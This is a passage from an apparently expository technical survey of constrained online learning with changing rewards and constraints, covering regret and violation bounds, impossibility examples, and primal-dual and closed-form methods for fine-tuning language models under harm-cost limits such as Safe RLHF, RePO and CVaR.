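where c₁ and c₂ are small positive constants. These extra terms allow for the change in expected cost from one policy to the next, which the learner can't compute without knowing the transitions.

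In a linear CMDP, known features describe the rewards, costs and transitions. The learner's confidence bounds must cover every policy it might use, and each mixing step makes this class of policies more complex. The learner therefore mixes only about once every T^(3/4) episodes, and its regret and weak violation are of order T^(3/4). These were the first sublinear bounds for linear CMDPs with arbitrarily changing rewards.

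*Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Algorithm for Learning Linear Mixture CMDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) improves the rate to √T. In a linear mixture CMDP, each transition probability is a weighted sum of known features, and the learner has to find the weights. The algorithm's confidence bounds no longer have to cover all policies, so it can mix in every episode. It also gives noisier observations less weight, which improves the dependence on the number of steps H.

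With d features, regret and weak violation are of order √(d²H³T) when d is large, which matches the lower bound for unconstrained problems up to logarithmic factors. For H = 3 steps and a Slater margin of ρ = 0.4, "large" means more than about 290 features, ignoring constants. With fewer features, a regret term of order H⁵√T/ρ² can dominate. The learner does not need to know the margin, but both algorithms require the whole reward function after each episode, including the rewards of actions not taken.

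### Why changing constraints are harder

The constraints can also change, with excess costs (cost minus threshold) between −1 and 1. In the following two cases, a learner chooses between a risky arm and a safe arm over 1,000 rounds. The cases have the same first half but different second halves. Each entry gives the reward and the excess cost.

| Arm | First 500 rounds | Last 500 rounds, case 1 | Last 500 rounds, case 2 |
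|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 1, +1 | 0, −1 | 1, +1 |
| Safe | 0, −0.2 | 0, −0.2 | 0, 0 |

In case 1, always pulling the risky arm earns 500 and meets the limit exactly, because the savings in the second half cancel the earlier excess. A learner that pulls the risky arm N times in the first half earns only N.

In case 2, the same learner has a total excess of N − 0.2(500 − N) = 1.2N − 100 after 500 rounds, and nothing it does later can reduce this. It therefore avoids a violation only if N is at most 83. Because the two cases are indistinguishable during the first half, the learner would also pull the risky arm at most 83 times in that half of case 1, giving a regret of at least 417. If it always pulls the risky arm in the first half, it has no regret in case 1 but a violation of at least 500 in case 2. These numbers grow in proportion to T, so regret or violation must be linear in at least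 one case. Showing the learner the costs of both arms after each round would not help, because it would still have no information about later rounds.

*Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* (Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu, 2009) first proved that a learner cannot in general match the best reward it could have earned within the constraints had it known the environment's choices in advance. The two cases above follow a later construction in *No-Regret is not enough! Bandits with General Constraints through Adaptive Regret Minimization* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Celli, 2024). That construction gives the safe arm a tiny margin in the second half of case 2, so the result holds even under the Slater condition.

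Researchers have since weakened the goal in several ways. A learner can aim for a fraction of the best reward, accept bounds that grow with the amount of change, or compete with a benchmark that must be safe at every moment.

### Competing with a fraction of the best reward

Suppose some policy stays at least ρ below the threshold in every round. Mix it with any other policy π, playing π with probability ρ/(1 + ρ) and the safe policy otherwise. Since π exceeds the threshold by at most 1, the mixture's excess cost is at most

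ρ/(1 + ρ) · 1 − 1/(1 + ρ) · ρ = 0

in every round, however the constraints change. Rewards are never negative, so the mixture earns at least a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of what π earns. This holds even if π is the best policy without any constraint. A learner whose regret against such mixtures is of order √T therefore earns at least this fraction of the best reward, minus a term of order √T.

For ρ = 0.2, the fraction is one sixth. No algorithm with sublinear violation can guarantee a larger fraction, since a learner that avoids violation in the two-case example earns only 83 of the 500 available. The guarantee is still weak, because always pulling A in the running example earns half as much as always pulling B.

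The fraction is slightly larger if costs cannot exceed the threshold by as much as 1. With costs between 0 and 1 and a threshold of 0.3, the largest excess is 0.7, and the same argument gives 0.2/0.9, or about 22%.

In the knapsack problem, where the run stops when a budget is gone, the learner can skip a round without using any budget. If the budget is ρ per round, playing any policy with probability ρ and skipping otherwise uses at most ρ per round on average. The learner can therefore secure a fraction ρ of the best reward, up to lower-order terms. With a budget of 300 for 1,000 rounds, that fraction is 30%. The fraction stays constant only if the budget is proportional to the number of rounds T, and for smaller budgets it has to shrink as T grows. Bernasconi and colleagues report that LagrangeBwK guarantees a fraction of order 1/(m log T) with m resources. A later analysis improved this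 to 1/(log m · log T), which is the best possible order.

An algorithm with a best-of-both-worlds guarantee works whether or not the constraints change, without needing advance information about which case applies. If the costs come from fixed distributions, its regret against the best permitted policy is of order √T. If they change arbitrarily, it earns a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of that policy's reward. Constraint violation is of order √T in both cases.

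### When two good learners still violate the constraint

When distributions are fixed, the primal-dual method works if both the primal and dual learners have small regret over the whole run. Bernasconi and colleagues show that this can fail when constraints change. Their example has three arms, and each entry again gives the reward and the excess cost.

| Arm | Rounds 1–1,000 | Rounds 1,001–2,000 | Rounds 2,001–3,000 |
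|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0, −0.2 | 0, −0.2 | 0, −0.2 |
| X | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, +0.2 |
| Y | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, +0.2 |

Suppose the primal learner pulls X for 1,000 rounds and Y for the remaining 2,000, while the dual learner keeps the multiplier at 0 for 2,000 rounds and then raises it to 5. The primal learner's reward minus priced cost is 1,000 in each of the first two phases and −1,000 in the last, for a total of 1,000. Always pulling the safe arm would also have given 1,000, all of it from the last phase, and always pulling either of the other two arms would have given zero. The dual learner couldn't have done better with any fixed multiplier up to 5. So neither learner has any regret, yet the total violation is 200 and grows in proportion to T.

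The primal learner did so well in the first two phases that its total regret stayed low even though it did not respond to the change in the third. To prevent this, Bernasconi and colleagues require both learners to be weakly adaptive, meaning that their regret must be sublinear on every stretch of consecutive rounds. The primal learner above has a regret of 2,000 against the safe arm in the last phase alone, so a weakly adaptive learner would have to switch.

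This requirement also keeps the multiplier bounded without a cap, much as with fixed distributions. While the multiplier is above 2/ρ, a primal learner with small regret over those rounds has to keep costs below the threshold, which brings the multiplier down. The learner therefore doesn't need ρ as an input, and it couldn't estimate ρ from early rounds if the constraints may change later.

With one constraint, violation is of order √(KT)/ρ, up to logarithmic factors. Regret against the best permitted policy or the fraction is of order √(KT)/ρ². The method also works when an adversary chooses the contexts, if the learner has good regression models for rewards and costs.

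The theorem's constants are very large. For ρ = 0.2, it allows the multiplier to reach 65 and requires a very small step size. The resulting violation bound exceeds T, and is therefore vacuous, until the run passes a trillion rounds.

*Beyond Primal-Dual Methods in Bandits with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* achieves the same kind of guarantee without multipliers. It keeps an estimate of each arm's excess cost and, after the arm's n-th pull, updates it by

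new estimate = old estimate + ((1 + Γ)/n) · (observed excess − old estimate).

With Γ = 0, the estimate is the ordinary average, which works well for fixed distributions but reacts slowly to changes. The algorithm therefore raises Γ when total violation exceeds a level of order √(Kt), which almost never happens with fixed distributions. The estimate then gives more weight to recent costs, and the estimated set of permitted policies moves away from arms whose costs have risen.

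The fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) follows from the estimate always being a weighted average of observed costs. The estimate is therefore at most −ρ for an arm that is always safe by a margin of ρ, and at most 1 for any other arm. A mixture that plays π with probability ρ/(1 + ρ) and the safe arm otherwise passes the test in every round, so the learner competes with this mixture throughout.

The value of ρ affects only the size of the fraction, not the regret bound or the violation bound. For three arms and 99% confidence, the violation bound falls below T after about 290,000 rounds, which is still many but far fewer than the trillion needed with multipliers.

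### Measuring how much the constraints change

A guarantee of one sixth of the best reward is unsatisfying if the constraints change only briefly. In *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, Stradi and colleagues give bounds that grow with the amount of change. They compare each arm's mean cost in each round with a fixed reference value for that arm and add up the differences over all arms and rounds. The corruption C is the smallest total that any choice of reference values can give. With several constraints, C is the largest of their totals. Changes in rewards do not affect C. If arm B's mean cost rises from 0.6 to 0.9 in 100 of 10,000 rounds, C is 30. In the two-case example, C is proportional to T.

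Under full feedback, the learner sees the rewards and costs of all arms after each round. It can then keep both regret and strong violation to order √T + C without knowing C, ignoring logarithmic factors and a factor of 1/ρ on C in the regret.

The algorithm builds the usual optimistic set of permitted policies from average costs. A change in the constraints can push the best policy out of this set, but after t rounds the policy misses the estimated limit by at most 2C/t. If the learner plays the best policy with probability

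ρ/(ρ + 2C/t)

and a strictly safe policy otherwise, the mixture is back in the set. With C = 30 and ρ = 0.2, this probability is 77% after 1,000 rounds and 97% after 10,000. The reward lost to the safe policy adds up to order (C/ρ) log T.

Because this mixture changes over time, the learner needs small regret against a moving target. The proof divides the run into phases that double in length and fixes the target within each phase, so there are only about log₂ T targets. The learner mixes in the uniform distribution with weight 1/T in every round, which lets it adapt quickly when a new phase starts. The same rates hold if the learner sees only the reward of the arm it pulled, as long as it sees every arm's cost.

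If the learner sees only the cost of the arm it pulled, its estimate of an arm's cost can be off by about C/n after n pulls of that arm. With changing rewards, the learner may rarely pull the arms that the best policy uses, so this error may stay large. Stradi and colleagues therefore force exploration by pulling each arm T^β times at the start. With β = 1/2, strong violation is still of order √T + C, but regret rises to order √T + C√T. They also assume that a single arm, not just a mixture of arms, is strictly safe in every round.

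With a million rounds and C = 1,000, the regret bound then guarantees nothing. A longer exploration phase with β = 3/4 lowers it to about 63,000 but raises the violation bound from about 2,000 to about 33,000, ignoring constants and the number of arms. Stradi and colleagues conjecture that no algorithm can fully close the gap to the full-feedback bound. An earlier algorithm achieves √T + C while observing only the pulled arm, but its C also includes changes in rewards.

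### Moving benchmarks and slow changes

The two-case example relies on a benchmark that exceeds the budget in the first half and makes up for it in the second. *Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) limits this by comparing the learner only with policies that stay within the budget over every window of K rounds, where K is now the window length. If the window is shorter than 1,000 rounds, the policy of always pulling the risky arm no longer qualifies.

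*Bandits in Flux* (Si Salem, 2026) uses a benchmark that can change its policy between rounds but must satisfy the constraint in every round. In the first half of the two-case example, this benchmark can pull the risky arm with probability at most one sixth, so it earns 83 instead of 500 in case 1.

A moving benchmark can also follow changes in the rewards, which makes it harder to match. The regret bound therefore depends on two measures of change. The path length P adds up how much the benchmark's arm probabilities change between rounds, and the variation V adds up the largest change in any arm's reward. Si Salem's primal-dual algorithm observes only the arm it pulls. Up to logarithmic factors, its regret is of order

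min( √(PT), V^(1/3) · T^(2/3) )

and its weak violation is of order √T. No algorithm can improve on this regret rate, even without constraints. The analysis assumes that one policy is strictly safe in every round.

The learner has to know P and V in advance to reach this rate. If the benchmark switches completely from one arm to another ten times in a million rounds, then P = 20 and the first term is about 4,500, ignoring constants. When the learner doesn't know P, the corresponding bound is √P · T^(2/3), or about 45,000.

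None of these methods keeps every round safe. Doing so requires a limit on how fast the constraints can change, since a sudden change could make any policy unsafe before the learner notices. *Safety in the Face of Adversity* (Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy, 2025) assumes that the excess cost of any decision changes by at most δ between consecutive rounds. The learner knows a safe first decision and sees the full loss and cost functions after each round. In the simplest version, it picks the best decision under the last round's constraint, tightened by δ, so the decision is safe even if the constraint shifts by the full δ.

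For strongly convex losses, regret against the best permitted decision of each round is of order √((V + δT)T), where V measures how much the losses vary. With fixed losses, a million rounds and δ = 0.0001, this is about 10,000, ignoring constants. For regret to be sublinear, δ must shrink as T grows. This rate does not apply directly to bandits, because their expected reward is linear in the policy. Hamoud and colleagues also prove sublinear regret for general convex losses, but the learner still needs full feedback.

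### Changing constraints in episodes

A bandit is a one-step episode, so the impossibility result also applies to episodic problems. The algorithm without multipliers extends to them too. Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, apply the same adaptive cost estimates to each state-action pair. Their algorithm, WC-OPS, allows rewards to change arbitrarily throughout. Before each episode, it searches over the occupancy measures that are plausible under the estimated transitions and permitted under the estimated costs.

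With fixed cost distributions, regret and strong violation are both of order √T, even if no policy has a margin below the threshold. An earlier primal-dual algorithm with a best-of-both-worlds guarantee achieved only T^(3/4) without a margin and √T/ρ² with a margin of ρ, and it bounded only weak violation.

With arbitrarily changing constraints, WC-OPS keeps weak violation at order √T without a Slater margin. The reward guarantee is again a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the best unconstrained reward, so it guarantees nothing when ρ is zero. Here ρ is also harder to achieve than the usual Slater margin, because some policy must have excess cost of at most −ρ in every state and action it uses, in every episode, whereas the usual margin applies only to the expected total.

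WC-OPS needs more computation than a multiplier update, because it solves an optimisation problem over occupancy measures before every episode. Its regret bound is also so loose that, with 15 combinations of state and step, two actions and three steps, the bound exceeds the largest possible regret for more than a billion episodes. In simulations with fixed distributions, WC-OPS violated the constraints less than OptCMDP, the linear-programming method of Efroni and colleagues, and had about the same regret.

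The corruption bounds partly carry over. The earlier algorithm with bounds of order √T + C was designed for episodic problems, but its C includes changes in rewards. The newer result, which allows rewards to change arbitrarily, covers only bandits.

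## Training language models under a cost constraint

Developers often fine-tune a language model to be as helpful as possible while limiting the harm in its replies. This problem is a constrained contextual bandit. The prompt is the context, the whole reply is one action, and the policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to every possible reply. One learned model scores how helpful a reply is, and another scores how harmful it is. The limit usually applies to the expected harm score over prompts and replies.

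The set of actions is far larger than in earlier examples. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are more than 10^89 possible replies of 20 tokens, so the learner cannot keep a separate estimate for each.

### Tokens as steps of an episode

A model writes its reply one token at a time, so a reply can also be treated as an episode in a CMDP. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) does this, with the text so far as the state and each added token as an action. The next state is always the old text plus the new token, so the learner has no transition probabilities to estimate. Each finished reply corresponds to exactly one path through the states. If reward and cost depend only on the finished reply, the bandit and the CMDP therefore have the same policies, with the same expected rewards and costs.

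Training has to estimate how much each token contributed to the reward and cost scores, which come only after the last token. The learner usually does this by training extra models that predict the final reward and cost from an unfinished reply.

Conversations are harder because the learner does not know how the user will respond, so the transitions are uncertain again. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats a conversation as a CMDP with no fixed end and proves that its primal-dual algorithms converge to the optimum.

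### Safe RLHF

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. If they make only one overall comparison, each annotator has to decide how much harm to accept in exchange for helpfulness. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated judgments of helpfulness and harm, and was the first work to combine RLHF with a cost constraint.

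Their annotators first labelled each reply as safe or harmful, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked replies to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Annotators agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

The reward model R assumes that people prefer reply y to reply y′ with probability

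σ(R(x, y) − R(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Comparisons alone cannot set a meaningful threshold for a cost model, because adding the same number to every score leaves the differences unchanged. Dai and colleagues therefore also train the cost model on safety labels, so that harmful replies score above zero and harmless ones score below it.

They initially wanted every possible reply to have a cost of at most zero. Because this is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, they limited the expected cost instead. The threshold was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. If J is a moving average of cost minus the threshold, the multiplier update is

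ln λ ← ln λ + αλJ.

Updating the logarithm of the multiplier λ keeps λ positive. With α = 0.04 and an excess cost of J = 2, one update raises λ by about 8% when λ = 1 but by only 0.08% when λ = 0.01, so a multiplier that has fallen close to zero recovers slowly. The language model trains on (reward − λ × cost) / (1 + λ), where dividing by 1 + λ prevents a large multiplier from causing large steps.

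Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this method to Alpaca-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model. From the second round on, they added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful replies. On the evaluation prompts, annotators judged 53.08% of the original model's replies harmful, but only 2.45% of the final model's. In human evaluations, the final model's Elo score, a rating based on pairwise comparisons, was 364 points higher than the original's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, these gains correspond to winning about 89% of comparisons with the original on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

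### The best policy in closed form

RLHF normally includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref, usually the model before this stage of training. The problem is then to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over prompts and β is the penalty weight. With this penalty, the best policy for a given multiplier has an explicit formula. For a single prompt, the Lagrangian is

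Σ_y π(y)(r(y) − λc(y)) − β Σ_y π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + λτ.

Define a new policy by reweighting the reference model:

π_λ(y) = π_ref(y) · exp((r(y) − λc(y))/β) / Z_λ,

where Z_λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) − λc(y) = β ln(π_λ(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z_λ. If we substitute this into the Lagrangian, the terms in π_ref cancel and leave

β ln Z_λ + λτ − β · KL(π ‖ π_λ).

The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π_λ, so π_λ is the unique best response. The dual function is the value it achieves, averaged over prompts:

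D(λ) = λτ + β · E_x[ln Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y))/β)].

The slope of D is τ minus the expected cost of π_λ. Its second derivative is the variance of cost under π_λ for a given prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by β. A variance cannot be negative, so D is convex. If costs lie between 0 and 1, the variance is at most 1/4, so D is also smooth. With one constraint, finding the multiplier therefore means minimising a smooth convex function of one variable, however many possible replies there are.

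Take only arms A and B, with equal reference probabilities and β = 0.1. The odds of B against A under π_λ are exp((0.4 − 0.5λ)/0.1). The threshold of 0.3 requires B to have probability 0.4, or odds of 2/3, so

λ* = (0.4 − 0.1 · ln(2/3))/0.5 ≈ 0.88.

Gradient descent on D with a step size of 1.6 gets there in three steps.

| Steps taken | λ | Probability of B | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.59 |
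| 1 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Without the penalty, A and B tied at the optimal multiplier of 0.8, so the multiplier alone could not determine the right mixture. With the penalty, it can, so a fixed weight on cost is enough in principle. The weight must be more precise when β is smaller. If λ is 0.01 too high, B's probability falls from 0.40 to 0.39 when β = 0.1, but to 0.29 when β = 0.01.

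Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100, and all gave a worse balance than the adaptive multiplier. This result is compatible with the formula, since the right weight may lie between the ones they tried, but it shows that guessing the weight works poorly.

### Finding the multiplier before training

*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the dual function in a two-stage method that avoids alternating between policy and multiplier updates.

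1. Sample replies from the reference model, score them for reward and safety, and minimise D on these samples.
2. Train the language model once, with the multiplier fixed at the result.

The first stage doesn't require training the language model, and the developer can reuse the same scores for other thresholds or penalty weights. Huang and colleagues used 1,000 prompts with 128 replies each. The multiplier stabilised after about 600 prompts, but was too high with fewer than about 100 replies per prompt, especially under strict limits. A small sample probably contains too few safe replies, so the method needs a larger multiplier to reach the required average.

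*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) reduces the number of models to train by building on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO works because the closed form with λ = 0 expresses reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities. A constrained version would seem to need comparisons based on reward minus λ times cost, which nobody has collected.

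Du and colleagues first train a policy π_r on helpfulness comparisons alone. Solving the closed form for cost then gives

c(x, y) = (β/λ) · ln(π_r(y | x)/π_λ(y | x)) + a term that depends only on x.

The last term cancels when we compare two replies to the same prompt, so comparisons of harmfulness can train π_λ directly. People then judge whether a sample of its replies is safe, and the algorithm updates λ. This requires training two models instead of the three that Safe RLHF needs.

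Du and colleagues either fixed λ or updated it with an existing cost model. Updating it added less than an hour of training and gave clearly better results than λ = 2. Dai and colleagues' final model still scored better on the Safe RLHF test prompts, but training it takes much more memory.

Du and colleagues bound the reward shortfall and excess cost of a policy drawn at random from those produced in training. The bound grows with the square root of the number of prompt–reply pairs, so it is vacuous for a real language model with 10^89 possible replies.

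*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the language model generates its reply, without retraining the model.

### Rare but severe replies

A limit on expected cost lets safe replies offset harmful ones. Suppose 99% of replies are safe, with a cost of −5, and 1% are harmful, with a cost of 20. The average is −4.75, well within Safe RLHF's stricter threshold of −3. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". In one of its experiments, the starting model already met the limit on average although nearly half its replies were unsafe, and training under that limit did not make it safer.

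RePO penalizes only the positive part of each reply's cost, so safe replies don't reduce the penalty. The weight on this penalty never decreases. The table compares RePO with Safe RLHF by the share of replies judged safe.

| Starting model | Training | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | 44% | 24% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 91% | 51% |
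| Alpaca-7B | RePO | 96% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | supervised only | 42% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | 77% | 46% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | 91% | 69% |

RePO is safer by both measures, but GPT-4 still rated more than a quarter of its replies unsafe. The cost model gives lenient scores here because training optimised against it. The two evaluations also used largely different prompts.

RePO aims to enforce a limit on realised cost, but no finite penalty can do so exactly, because the closed-form solution gives a positive probability to every reply the reference model can produce, including harmful ones. Peng and colleagues also point out that such a strict limit may leave no Slater margin, in which case strong duality is likely to fail.

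A less extreme option is to limit the average cost of the worst replies, called the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to reduce rare toxic outputs. In the example above, the CVaR of the worst 1% is 20, so a threshold of −3 would rule the policy out. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the language model the percentage of worst replies to average over as an input, so a user can ask for more caution, for example in medical advice, without retraining. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) instead imposes a separate constraint on each training example.

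Rare harm is also difficult to measure. At a billion replies a day, a harmful reply with a probability of one in a million occurs about 1,000 times a day. Estimating this probability to within about 10% by ordinary sampling takes around 100 million replies. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that needs far fewer. The method alters the model's internal activations to make harmful replies more common, samples from the altered model, and weights each reply by how likely the original model was to produce it.

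### Errors in the cost model

The multiplier responds to measured cost, so a biased cost model changes the effective limit. In the two-arm example, if the cost model scores every reply 0.05 too low, the multiplier settles where the true cost is 0.35, and B gets probability 0.5 instead of 0.4. The cost model still ranks the replies perfectly, so a test of ranking accuracy would not reveal the problem.

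*Safety as a Budget* (2026) finds this failure in models that handle images and text, and a second one in the training algorithm, GRPO. GRPO compares several replies to the same prompt and rescales their scores by their spread. If the replies differ only in cost, doubling the multiplier also doubles the spread, so the rescaled scores don't change and the multiplier has no effect. The fix is to correct the cost scores with a few hundred labelled replies and keep the multiplier out of the rescaling. This reduced harm on held-out prompts to 4.8%, from 8.9% under standard GRPO.

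Huang and colleagues require the trained model to be safer than the reference model by a fixed margin, so a uniform bias affects both models equally and cancels. They also prove that the loss in the objective and the shortfall in safety are at most proportional to the remaining errors of the reward and safety models. But they measure those errors on replies from the reference model, and training can greatly change how likely each reply is. With β = 0.1, if one reply's reward minus weighted cost is 1 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other's grows by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. An error on a reply that the reference model rarely gives can therefore become important. The theorem also assumes that the true optimal policy satisfies the constraint under the learned safety model, an assumption that Du and colleagues consider hard to verify.

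Researchers disagree about how to train the cost model. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) shows that comparisons can push a safe reply's score above zero just because another safe reply is slightly safer, and proposes training on safety labels alone. Dai and colleagues had earlier found that using a safety classifier's output as the cost was much less effective than combining labels with comparisons. Labels probably give a better threshold, while comparisons give more information about which of two harmful replies is worse.

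Much of the evidence also depends on the same few models. Huang, Peng, Du and their colleagues all experimented on Alpaca-7B and used the published Safe RLHF cost model for training, evaluation or both, so errors in that cost model could affect all their results.

### Neural policies and the final model

The closed form assumes that the learner can choose any distribution over replies. A neural network can represent only some of them, which can cause the duality gap already described for episodes. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025) proves a similar bound on this gap for language models that write database queries. Huang and colleagues used the dual function to predict the safety of trained models at eight margins, and the measured safety was close to the predictions, which is some evidence that the problem is manageable. Du and colleagues leave open whether their guarantees extend to neural policies.

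Oscillation is also a concern because the developer normally deploys the last model rather than an average over training. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, reduce it by extrapolating the excess cost. If the excess falls from 0.3 to 0.2, the multiplier update uses the extrapolated value of 0.1, so the multiplier slows down before it overshoots. They prove that the last policy converges to the optimum if the policy can represent any distribution, and to a neighbourhood of the optimum for neural policies.

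In Li and colleagues' example with one prompt and two replies, the standard method oscillates and the extrapolated one converges, both with step sizes of 0.6. A local calculation suggests that the standard method would also converge with steps below about 0.24 if it updates the policy and multiplier simultaneously, because the penalty for moving away from the reference model damps the oscillation. For their language-model experiments, Li and colleagues deliberately chose step sizes large enough to make the standard method unstable. The results therefore show that extrapolation tolerates large steps, but they don't show how often the standard method oscillates with ordinary ones.

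### Training in a sandbox

Most of this training happens before any user sees the model, and learned models score the replies. A harmful reply during training therefore usually hurts nobody, and the accumulated strong violation hardly matters. The developer needs a good final policy, as in pure exploration. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a guarantee that Safe RLHF lacks: with high confidence, the final policy satisfies its cost constraint.

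Even in a sandbox, annotators have to read harmful replies, and there is no sandbox when the model learns from its users. For such cases, *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every policy run during training to satisfy the constraints. Its algorithm perturbs the model slightly and learns from feedback on the perturbed versions. People read these versions' replies too, so the model has to stay far enough inside the limit to keep the perturbed versions safe. The paper proves that, with high probability, every perturbed version is safe.
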